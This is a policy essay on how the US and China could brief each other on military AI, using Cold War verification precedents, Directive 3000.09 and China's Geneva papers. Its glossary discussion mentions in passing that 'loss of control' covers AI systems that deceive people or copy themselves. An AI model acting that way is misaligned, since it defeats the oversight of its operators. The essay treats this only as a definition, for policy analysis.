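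Western reactions were cautious. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, asked whether the Soviet Union would destroy the withdrawn tanks, store them or station them farther back. It calculated that the Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO. The British government put the Pact's remaining advantage in tanks and artillery at about 2.5 to 1, down from 3 to 1 (Hansard 1988). Even for tanks, the two sides needed agreed rules about what to count and where.

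The choice of units revealed more than the totals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, Gorbachev had offered to withdraw only about a tenth of the troops in the three countries, but more than 40 percent of the tank divisions stationed forward. He also promised to remove assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly when it advances. In Politburo minutes from that December, published by the National Security Archive, he told his colleagues that critics had been able to point out that not a single tank or cannon had been withdrawn. He said the cuts had changed how people abroad saw Soviet policy as a whole.

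American intelligence agencies then tracked the withdrawals. The table compares Gorbachev's promises, including 300 tanks added later for Poland, with the estimates in the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989). The council wrote this secret memorandum about halfway through the two years.

| Reduction | Promised by 1991 | US estimate for September 1, 1989 |
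|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions leaving Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
| Tanks leaving Eastern Europe | 5,300 | Up to 2,800 |
| Tanks cut between the Atlantic and the Urals | 10,000 | About 1,600 |
| Artillery cut in the same area | 8,500 | About 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft cut in the same area | 800 | About 530 |

The third figure is low because most of the tanks that left Eastern Europe went to units and bases in the Soviet Union, although Marshal Akhromeyev had stated in January 1989 that all of them would be destroyed. In May his successor, Mikhail Moiseyev, said Moscow might keep some of the equipment, and in July Yazov admitted that some of the tanks were being used to re-equip units in the Soviet Union. The analysts also found that the divisions staying in Eastern Europe were receiving more artillery, which Soviet spokesmen had not fully acknowledged.

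The National Intelligence Council judged Gorbachev's withdrawal by what the remaining forces would be able to do, rather than by his officials' statements, which could have suggested that he was cheating. The forces would fall from 30 divisions to 24, lose half their tanks, and need much longer to prepare a large offensive. The analysts also considered Gorbachev's motives. He wanted to cut military spending and reach a treaty on conventional forces, and the West would almost certainly have discovered any serious cheating quickly. They concluded that the withdrawal was real and attributed the contradictions to a General Staff that was adjusting a program imposed on it from above. Kramer's account supports their inference, since he records that Akhromeyev resigned as chief of staff five days before the speech and later called the unreciprocated cuts a "betrayal".

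### War plans in the archives

Before 1987, what the Soviet Union said differed widely from what it planned. In 1982 it publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) introduces 193 records from Warsaw Pact member states, which show that the alliance planned for decades to attack Western Europe and to use nuclear weapons first. Its planners described this as forestalling a NATO attack. Well into the 1950s, the communist armies had concentrated on defending their own territory (NATO, 2001), but they shifted toward deep attacks in the 1960s.

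Boll reconstructs the later plans from East German files and interviews with former officers. Pact forces were to advance through West Germany along five routes, with a sixth possible through Austria and Switzerland. They expected to take the far north of West Germany within 100 hours and to reach the Spanish border in about five weeks. East Germany was to contribute eleven divisions, including five that the West did not know existed. It had also printed 4.9 billion marks in occupation money for West Berlin and stored 8,000 medals for bravery.

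The files show that the Pact would have fought offensively if war had come, but not that it meant to start one. Boll argues that these were more than contingency plans because planners had already assigned units and chosen nuclear targets, but war plans normally do both. The National Security Archive also notes that political leaders kept the decision to carry out the plans for themselves and never tried to carry them out.

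The evidence is less clear on how far the planning changed after 1987. Boll reports that East German forces simulated nuclear strikes in 1988, in 1989 and as late as June 1990. He thinks commanders were probably not deceiving their own leaders, and that the defensive doctrine described a posture the Pact hoped to reach one day. He also suggests that the exercises may have been meant partly to convince NATO that any war would turn nuclear. The *Czechoslovak Description of "Vltava-89" Exercise* (1989), however, describes Czechoslovak and Soviet staffs rehearsing in May 1989 how to stop an invasion before their own forces had fully mobilized. The staffs struggled to decide when a defensive doctrine allowed them to counterattack. They also simulated nuclear strikes, but found that they had partly forgotten how. Both accounts can be right if the doctrine spread unevenly, since Moscow could withdraw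 tanks faster than it could retrain staffs that had rehearsed attacks for a generation.

In January 1990, Major General Deim told the first Vienna seminar that East Germany's two armies had orders to hold wide areas behind the border. Western officers could check his tank numbers, at least roughly, but had no way to check the orders. The orders may have been new, or Deim may have described only the opening phase of a longer plan.

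A country can read a rival's secret plans and still misunderstand them. East German spies obtained the 1981 war plan of an American corps in West Germany, and their intelligence service recognized in its preface that the plan was defensive (the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*). Yet according to the National Security Archive, the Warsaw Pact's ideology led it to misinterpret such documents. The intelligence analysts apparently understood the evidence better than the Pact's planners did.

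Archives also open too late to help a listener. A historian found the Warsaw Pact's 1964 plan for the Czechoslovak front in a Prague archive in February 2000 (Wilson Center), more than 35 years after it was written.

### What the Vienna Document let states inspect

The CSCE's Vienna Document of 1990 gave governments a way to check one another's force numbers besides satellites and spies. States exchanged force data by December 15 and could check it by visiting active units on five days' notice. Each state had to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reported, up to fifteen visits, with no more than a fifth from the same country. A state with 900 units therefore had to accept fifteen visits, at most three of them from a single rival. The visitors had to send their report to every state, so states also learned from visits they didn't make.

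Fifteen visits can deter large lies but not small ones. Suppose a visit always exposes a misreported unit. If a state has misreported one unit in ten, fifteen visits to units chosen at random have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If it has misreported one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 14 percent. The host could also declare units unavailable up to five times a year, for 30 days in total. States had to list formations with hardly any peacetime staff but did not have to open them to visits, so reserve divisions like the five East Germany had hidden would have been hard to check.

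A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection of a specific area. It had to give its reasons, but the host could not delay the inspection by disputing them. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and search the area, except for sensitive sites, by land and air for 48 hours. They could also ask local commanders for briefings. Any state also had a right to timely clarification of anything that remained unclear about the measures.

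These checks could show whether a general's army was acquiring what it would need to act against the doctrine he had described, though they could not reveal his orders.

### What corresponds to a tank count

Military AI is harder to check because the important differences often lie in software. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An outsider may see a vehicle's sensors but not the program that interprets what they detect. Even if a state let inspectors examine the program, it could update it after they left.

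That possibility undermines the evaluation visits. An army given five days' notice cannot replace a regiment's tanks unnoticed, but it could load a more restrictive program onto the drones of the one unit the visitors have chosen. The table lists possible substitutes for the Vienna measures and the weaknesses of each.

| Vienna measure | Possible substitute for AI | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
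| Yearly force data | A list of fielded systems that can choose targets, with the rank of the person who must approve an attack | Systems left off the list, and settings that can be changed |
| Evaluation visit | Visitors watch an ordinary crew use a system and question its members | How the crew would act under attack |
| Short-notice inspection | Access to a command post during an exercise | Software loaded before or after the inspection |
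| Right to clarification | A deadline for answering questions about a system or an accident | Whether the answer is true |

Lamberth and Scharre discuss two technical remedies for the updating problem. Inspectors could install devices that report any change in a system's software, or engineers could build a restriction into the hardware. With the reporting devices, a routine improvement just before a crisis might look like preparation for war. Both remedies would require far more access than rivals give each other at a briefing.

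Conduct in the open is easier to verify. Two navies could agree on how their unmanned vessels should behave near other ships, and each could watch whether the other's vessels did so, without needing to know how the programs worked. This method fails when the conduct can't be observed, and Lamberth and Scharre give the use of AI in nuclear command as an example.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, add that possessing a general-purpose model reveals almost nothing about its intended use. A language model that summarizes reports can also help select targets, so a government can more easily lie about the model's purpose. They propose that states exchange the results of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and of red-teaming, which tries to make it misbehave. Rivals could also test a model together.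 They argue that this would reveal less about how a model works than handing over its design. However, even the test scores are sensitive for a weapon, and the tests give only a partial view because nobody can try every input.

One of their suggestions does fit a doctrine briefing. If a government has disclosed a weakness that later causes an accident, its claim that the accident was unintended becomes more credible. The Vienna Document applies a simpler version of this idea by having states report and explain hazardous military incidents to prevent misunderstandings.

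The quality of human review is even harder to observe. A camera may show a person pressing a button, but not whether the person understood the decision. Workload limits how much care reviewers can take. If four reviewers work for ten hours and approve 1,200 targets, they have an average of two minutes for each. At 12,000 targets, they have twelve seconds. An outsider who can estimate the number of strikes and the size of the staff could therefore show that a claim of careful review is false. The outsider could not use these figures to confirm that the review was careful, because a reviewer with two minutes may still approve everything.

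### What ordinary records reveal

Since rivals are unlikely to grant each other inspections soon, a listener will mostly have to rely on existing evidence. Published directives are the easiest to obtain. Lamberth and Scharre list several American ones, including ethical principles for military AI and a revised policy on autonomy in weapons. A public directive instructs a government's own officials, and foreigners can quote those instructions back to that government. Changes between editions also show where policy is moving. A directive will not show how often senior officials grant exceptions or what secret supplements add.

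Budgets and purchasing records show what a military is trying to obtain. For example, a tender for drones that can complete an attack after losing radio contact would cast doubt on a statement that an operator controls every strike. It would not prove the statement false, because the buyer may never field the drones or may disable the feature. Budgets are less useful for software than they were for tanks. A military can turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one with an update that costs little, and it may pay for a general-purpose model under an ordinary software contract.

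Training and exercises can expose differences between policy and practice that don't appear in documents. If a policy requires operators to question the software's recommendations, their courses should include cases in which the software is wrong. If a policy requires human approval, drones in an exercise should break off their attacks when jamming cuts them off from their operators. NATO learned a good deal about the Warsaw Pact by watching it train. But an army that knows it is being watched can put on an exercise for show, and Boll's theory about the nuclear drills of 1988 to 1990 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an army is rehearsing or performing for observers.

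War tests a policy most severely, because commanders are then most tempted to cut the time for review. Investigators can examine wreckage, count strikes and interview survivors, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same crater as one that a person steered, so a rival may not know which kind it has seen. Shoker and colleagues observe that autonomy is a matter of degree and has no agreed definition, and that reported uses of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to provoke a stronger reaction than the use of remotely piloted drones.

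A single record would do little to confirm or refute a briefing. Evidence is stronger when sources with different motives support the same conclusion, because a budget office, a training school and a manufacturer rarely coordinate their records to mislead a foreign analyst.

### A lawsuit in the United States and silence in China

In 2026 American courts produced evidence that no briefing would include. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),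 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

A Chinese analyst would naturally compare this record with an American official's assurance that people remain responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon may want to keep the option of using Claude in weapons that select and attack targets on their own, or it may already limit such weapons and refuse to let a supplier set the limits. The record is consistent with both readings, because the courts ruled on the designations and not on how the Pentagon would use the model. But the analyst could use the record to ask at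 a briefing which of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude are already forbidden under American policy, and in which document.

The court record is useful partly because neither side created it for Beijing, and each side's lawyers had good reason to expose weaknesses in the other's account. But litigants choose facts that help them win, and a foreign reader could easily mistake an argument about a company's rights for a statement of military doctrine.

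China's system produces much less evidence of this sort. Its courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a Chinese company could hardly challenge the defense ministry in public over the use of its models. The government publishes an annual total for defense spending, but its white papers have divided that total into only three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. A foreign reader cannot tell from these figures how much is spent on AI.

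Purchasing records have been more informative. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. Such contracts show what the military was buying, but seldom who must approve an attack. Chinese military newspapers and journals also discuss problems in training, although an officer's article may express a personal view, and editors choose which problems to publish. American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces can watch Chinese exercises near Taiwan. There is almost no battlefield evidence, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

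In an exchange of briefings, Chinese officials could test American statements against directives, budget documents, lawsuits and recent wars, while American officials would have to rely more on what they heard in the room. The Americans could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a chance to question the crew of a fielded system or to watch the system lose contact with its operator. Chinese officials might answer that American openness is a domestic choice and creates no obligation. They would still have to decide whether they wanted to be believed, because an unsupported statement from Beijing would start with less evidence behind it than the same statement from Washington.

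## What a briefing on military AI policy would contain

A first briefing on military AI would mostly cover documents that the listeners had already read. The Pentagon publishes its rule on autonomous weapons, including the titles of the officials who must approve them. China has published general positions, mainly for United Nations meetings, but no comparable rule for its own forces. Most of the new information would come from questions about what these texts do not specify.

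### Principles

In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, labeled responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's personnel must exercise judgment, remain responsible for what the AI does, and take steps to reduce unintended bias. They must understand the technology well enough to audit it, test it for defined uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies these principles to AI in weapons.

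The United States has also promoted similar standards abroad. In 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it commit, without legal obligation, to review whether military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, train users not to trust it too readily, test it throughout its life, and keep the ability to deactivate it. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out. Besides the United States, 54 countries now support the declaration, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), but China does not.

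It is uncertain how closely the Pentagon follows its own principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with 2021 guidelines developed from the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent 300 projects, but a Chinese delegation would have many questions to ask about the results.

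American leaders have also put more weight on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also required that the AI be reliable, steerable and controllable. A rival at the briefing would want to know which instruction a program manager follows when a test takes longer than the schedule allows.

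China set out its principles on military AI in December 2021, in a position paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons. It asked all countries, and major powers especially, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to pursue hegemony. It also called for necessary human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, accountability mechanisms and operator training, and said that humans bear the ultimate responsibility. China again urged major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI in President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and it took a similar position in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. All of this advice presumably applies to China too, but none of it is specific enough to guide a Chinese officer's decisions.

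The American principles mostly concern how a military builds and uses a system, while the Chinese ones concern what governments should use it for. Each government could therefore respect its own principles while doing what the other fears. In NSPM-11, the United States seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which China, in its paper, asks major powers to renounce. The United States could pursue that advantage with well-tested, auditable weapons. China could sincerely oppose hegemony and still field a drone that nobody had tested against jamming.

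### Human judgment and human control

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level would vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long to deploy a weapon that then finds its own targets. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the directive came out in January 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

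The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, rank them and time the shot. The operator can select a specific group of targets, so a drone sent to destroy the column of tanks on a certain road is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is too broad to count as the operator's selection.

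China drew a different line in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its users can comply with the laws of war.

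For example, suppose a drone circles over an area for an hour and attacks any air-defense radar it detects, while an operator watches and can call it off. This is an autonomous weapon under the American directive and needs approval from senior officials, who may grant it, while under the Chinese paper it is acceptable. Now suppose jamming cuts the link. The American classification stays the same, but the drone no longer fits China's acceptable category, because nobody can suspend it. It does not fit the unacceptable category either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, as appears to be the paper's meaning, China has condemned a weapon that hardly any military would want and left open the cases likely to arise in a war.

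An American who says "we are developing autonomous weapons" and a Chinese official who says "we oppose unacceptable autonomous weapons" could therefore be talking about identical drones. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua University dialogue wrote parallel glossaries to catch such misunderstandings. The American glossary takes its definition of an autonomous weapon word for word from Directive 3000.09. Even Americans use the term inconsistently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

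"Control" is harder still because it has several meanings. In the American glossary, to control forces means to direct them on a commander's authority. "Meaningful human control" requires more, including that an operator make an informed decision and know enough about the target to judge whether an attack is lawful. "AI controllability" is the ability to understand and manage how a system reaches its decisions, and "loss of control" extends to systems that deceive people or copy themselves. NSPM-11 defines controllability differently, as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander who sends a swarm of drones into a valley controls it in the glossary's sense, even if no operator knows enough about the individual targets to have meaningful human control.

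Chinese terms add a further difficulty because *zizhu*, the word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon", also means self-reliant. Chinese technology policy often pairs it with *kekong*, "controllable", to describe equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A Chinese official who promises controllable AI may therefore be thinking partly of who made the chips. American officials have a similar concern, since NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. The two delegations could agree that control is important while both are thinking about suppliers, without discussing who approves an attack.

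The American glossary lists six steps under the heading "chain of decision", from identifying a target to terminating and resetting the task. The definitions under that heading explain how forces find, identify and validate targets, but leave out termination and reset. This gap would matter in a briefing because China's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons depends largely on whether people can terminate the task. The two sides would need to agree on what termination means, since recalling a drone before it attacks is different from switching it off after it has hit the wrong vehicle.

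The two governments are closest on nuclear weapons, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use them. A White House framework from the same year forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from the steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 has since rescinded the national security memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with "associated guidance". Other American documents contain the same policy, so it may well still apply, but the briefing would need to confirm this, which an American official could do in one sentence.

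### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

An American briefer would first have to say which version of the directive was in force. The January 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5 NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews afterward, so a new text was due by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. Congress may also change the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft Senate legislation with uncertain prospects and a House version that leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

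Under the 2023 text, officials begin by checking whether the directive applies. It covers armed systems from guided munitions to ships, but not cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles. They then ask whether the weapon is autonomous and, if so, whether it is exempt from senior review. The exemptions cover four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that the military does not intend to use in any autonomous mode
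- defenses of bases, crewed ships and other crewed platforms that an operator supervises and that fire at objects such as missiles to stop sudden or massed attacks
- similar defenses of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use neither lethal nor physical force, and only against objects

A gun that shoots down incoming missiles while its crew supervises is therefore exempt, but the same gun would need a review before the crew could set it to fire at people automatically. The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a drone that can choose its own targets needs no senior review if it is intended only for targets that an operator has picked. The directive forbids commanders to use the drone in any other way without approval, but an enemy who captured it could not tell from the hardware which rule its operators had followed.

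Every other autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in that group. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them. The table summarizes the main points they must verify.

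| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
| Limits in time and area | The weapon keeps to what its commander intends, or stops or asks an operator | Operators have training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in use and surroundings |
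| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have included possible enemy actions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level. It publishes no figure for what is acceptable. A new version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. When a weapon's software changes every few weeks, how often it needs new approval depends largely on who decides which differences are substantial.

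When the military need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the general requirement for human judgment or the military services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews. But the text sets no time limit on waivers, and a rival would most expect the Pentagon to use them during a war. Tests, exercises and experiments also do not count as fielding, so a foreign navy that watches an American exercise may see a weapon that nobody has yet approved for combat.

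The public knows far less about how the Pentagon applies the procedure. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Four years later, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had entered it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Since late 2024, a law has required the Pentagon to report periodically to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must therefore keep some record of its decisions, even if it doesn't publish that record.

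Two recent developments would raise further questions for Chinese officials. The first is targeting software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies point out in *Defining Autonomy* that people usually apply the directive to the drone or missile, although the software that commands it may choose what to strike and when. They want the new text to cover such software explicitly. If an officer still chooses every target from the software's list, the system is at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, however little time the officer has. The Pentagon could therefore let software make more of the real decisions each year without changing the text.

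The second is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon wants to give it "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, military departments, Special Operations Command and defense agencies submit weapons for review, while other combatant commands only use them. A command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons would need a clear role in that review.

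### What is known of the Chinese process

China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Official summaries of regulations that took effect in February 2022 describe performance trials for weapons, followed by operational trials and assessments of equipment in service. It is not publicly known whether autonomy triggers an additional review, who must approve an autonomous weapon, which weapons are exempt, or whether a commander can waive the rules in wartime. The most important decisions presumably reach the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi that commands the armed forces.

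A little more is known about legal review. China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy. At the Geneva talks in 2018, China acknowledged that national reviews had some value in preventing misuse. It has not said which office conducts its reviews or whether that office has ever rejected a weapon.

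If a Chinese official could not say who approves an autonomous weapon, the Americans would not know whether the official was concealing a rule or China had not written one. Carlucci had the same problem with Yazov in 1988. It would help to ask whether a rule exists before asking what it contains. If the answer were "our regulations are still under study," the Americans would be disappointed, but they would learn that they might still influence the regulations.

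### A sample one-day agenda

The first meeting could fit into one day if each side sent its texts in advance and the speakers did not read them aloud. The American delegation could include the director of the office that receives requests for senior review, a Pentagon lawyer, and an officer who has operated an autonomous weapon. China could send people with similar jobs from the Central Military Commission's joint staff and equipment departments. The sides would take turns answering first, so that neither could always adjust its answers to the other's.

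| Time | Subject | Question for the American side | Question for the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Terms | Does "autonomous weapon" include software that picks targets for other weapons? | Must a weapon have all five characteristics to be unacceptable? |
| 10:00 | Principles | What happens if following the 2020 principles would delay a program? | Which orders apply the 2021 position paper to your own forces? |
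| 11:15 | Human control | Who decides what level of judgment is "appropriate"? | Who must be able to suspend a weapon, and what if its link fails? |
| 1:30 | Approval | Which directive is in force, and how long can a waiver last? | Who approves an autonomous weapon, and who can refuse? |
| 3:00 | An accident at sea | Your unmanned vessel rams one of our ships. Whom do we call, and what will you tell us? | The same question about a Chinese vessel |
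| 4:15 | Unanswered questions | When will you reply in writing? | The same question |

Both sides could answer most of these questions in a few sentences without disclosing how well any weapon works. Discussing the accident would probably produce the most practical answers, because both navies would need to know which telephone number to call. It would also test the morning's general statements. For example, an official who had said a person always remains responsible would have to say which person, and whether that person would know what the vessel had been doing.

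The last session is needed because officials will often need permission to answer. The CSCE states set aside time for written clarification in their yearly exchange of military budgets, and an AI briefing could allow time for it too. A written reply is slower and more guarded than a spoken one, but several offices will have agreed on it, and the other side can quote it at the next meeting.

### What each side would withhold

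Both governments would have good reasons to refuse to answer some questions. The next table lists what they have published, what they could add fairly safely, and what they would probably keep secret.

| Subject | Already public | What a briefing could add | Probably withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five American principles and the political declaration; China's 2021 paper | Who enforces them, and what happens to a program that falls short | Shortcomings of particular weapons |
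| Human control | The American design rule; China's two categories | Examples of decisions that a person must always make | Seconds allowed for a veto, and the size of attack that triggers automatic fire |
| Approval | American signatories, checks and exemptions; China's general testing stages | How long reviews take, how often officials refuse, and the number of waivers | Weapons under review, test results and acceptable error rates |
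| Lost communications | American weapons must stop or ask an operator if they cannot keep to their limits; people must be able to suspend acceptable Chinese ones | What an unmanned vessel does near foreign ships | How long a weapon keeps searching, and what kind of jamming stops it |

The most sensitive items are thresholds, the points at which a system or its crew changes what it does. The Pentagon openly exempts defenses against "saturation attacks", which send more missiles than a crew could handle one at a time. If an enemy learned that a ship switched to automatic fire at ten incoming missiles, it could send nine and hope that the crew reacted too slowly, or send ten cheap decoys to make the ship waste its ammunition. An enemy that learned a drone abandoned its mission after 30 seconds without a signal would know how long to jam it.

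Even disclosing a safety rule can carry some risk. If unmanned boats always turned away when another vessel came within 500 meters, a rival that knew this could use fishing boats to herd them out of a strait. A navy might still disclose the distance to avoid collisions, or promise only that its boats follow the international rules for preventing collisions and that a person monitors them. The briefer would need to know beforehand which numbers protect both sides and which help only an attacker.

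Sometimes a government can describe a threshold without giving its value. An official could explain that a ship's captain decides when to switch the defenses to automatic, that the captain must record the reason, and that automatic mode ends when the attack does. A rival would learn who is responsible, but not how many missiles it would take to prompt the switch. The other delegation can fairly press for this kind of answer, and military secrecy would be a weak excuse for refusing it.

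### When one side publishes more

If both delegations only recited their published policies, neither would learn much. An American official could speak for an hour about signatures and exemptions without going beyond the published directive, but any detail China added about its approval process would be new. China would therefore have to disclose more to fill the same speaking time. Chinese officials would probably notice this, which is one reason they might prefer to discuss general principles.

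American officials may feel that they have already shared their policy without receiving a briefing in return, although the Pentagon would publish the directive even if China published nothing. Publication still gives China an advantage, because its planners can study the rules for exemptions and waivers in detail. But withdrawing the text would not make China more open, and it would make American assurances harder to believe.

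In a better bargain, the United States would offer unpublished information in return for something basic from China. For example, American officials could say how many autonomous weapons had gone through senior review since 2023 and how many waivers the deputy secretary had granted, without naming any weapon. China could say which body approves such weapons and what kinds of evidence it examines. Both answers would go beyond the public record without helping an enemy defeat a particular system. A review count of zero would also be informative, and Chinese officials would want to know whether it meant that the Pentagon was fielding no such weapons or exempting them all.

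The United States would first have to be willing to tell China things it may not have told its allies. In a letter published in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had briefed allies and partners on its fielding of autonomous weapons. Japan or South Korea would reasonably object to hearing about American approval rules from Beijing. Washington could avoid this by giving allies the same briefing a few weeks earlier, which would also let it rehearse.

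American policy could also become less open. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the Pentagon does not have to publish a revised directive in full. If the new version moved important rules into the annex, the gap in openness between the two countries would narrow because the United States disclosed less, and a briefing would have more to explain.

Agreeing on four or five questions that both sides must answer would be more practical than requiring China to publish as much as the United States before talks begin. The first questions would be who approves a weapon and what happens when communications fail. If China answered none of them after two or three meetings, American officials would have good reason to stop offering unpublished details. They could still attend to ask about accidents, since even a one-sided explanation would be more useful than none.

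### The case for exchanging policy

The fullest early argument for such talks is in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the original directive. The paper lists direct talks between armed forces, unofficial dialogues between experts, public statements of norms and a possible code of conduct as ideas to examine, without endorsing any of them. Horowitz later headed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives requests for senior review under Directive 3000.09, part of the process an American delegation would have to explain.

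Their main worry, which Brundage shares, was a race to the bottom on safety, in which each military shortens its testing for fear that the other will field new weapons first. They also thought AI could make military power harder to judge, because more of it would depend on software, or easier to judge, because AI could improve intelligence collection and analysis. If an autonomous system fired on another country's forces, that country might not know whether the attack was deliberate. If the system had no communications link, the government that sent it might be unable to call it back, even after agreeing to a cease-fire.

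Horowitz and Scharre valued private talks between armed forces because officers can speak more freely and ask follow-up questions. In one of their examples, a military explains how an autonomous vehicle will behave before sending it into a disputed area. They also suggested that militaries ask about investments that could threaten both sides, such as automation in nuclear operations. They conceded that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is low and both sides most need them.

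They were more cautious about written codes. Negotiators might quarrel over details and then set up rival forums, as happened with rules for cyberspace. A vague code might also satisfy governments enough that they never agreed on anything specific. And a country that held back because it believed others were complying would be vulnerable if they cheated. Democracies would be at particular risk because their bureaucracies tend to enforce signed agreements. A briefing avoids most of these problems because nobody has to agree on a text or give up a weapon, but for the same reason it can do less to stop a race.

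They acknowledged that their evidence that such measures work is mixed. India and China had several agreements to prevent clashes along their disputed border, but soldiers still fought and died there in 2020. Both sides did generally keep to the agreed ban on firearms, which probably reduced deaths. The ban was a specific rule that every soldier could recognize. A briefing on general principles gives soldiers nothing so clear to follow, which is a good reason to spend part of the day on lost links and collisions.

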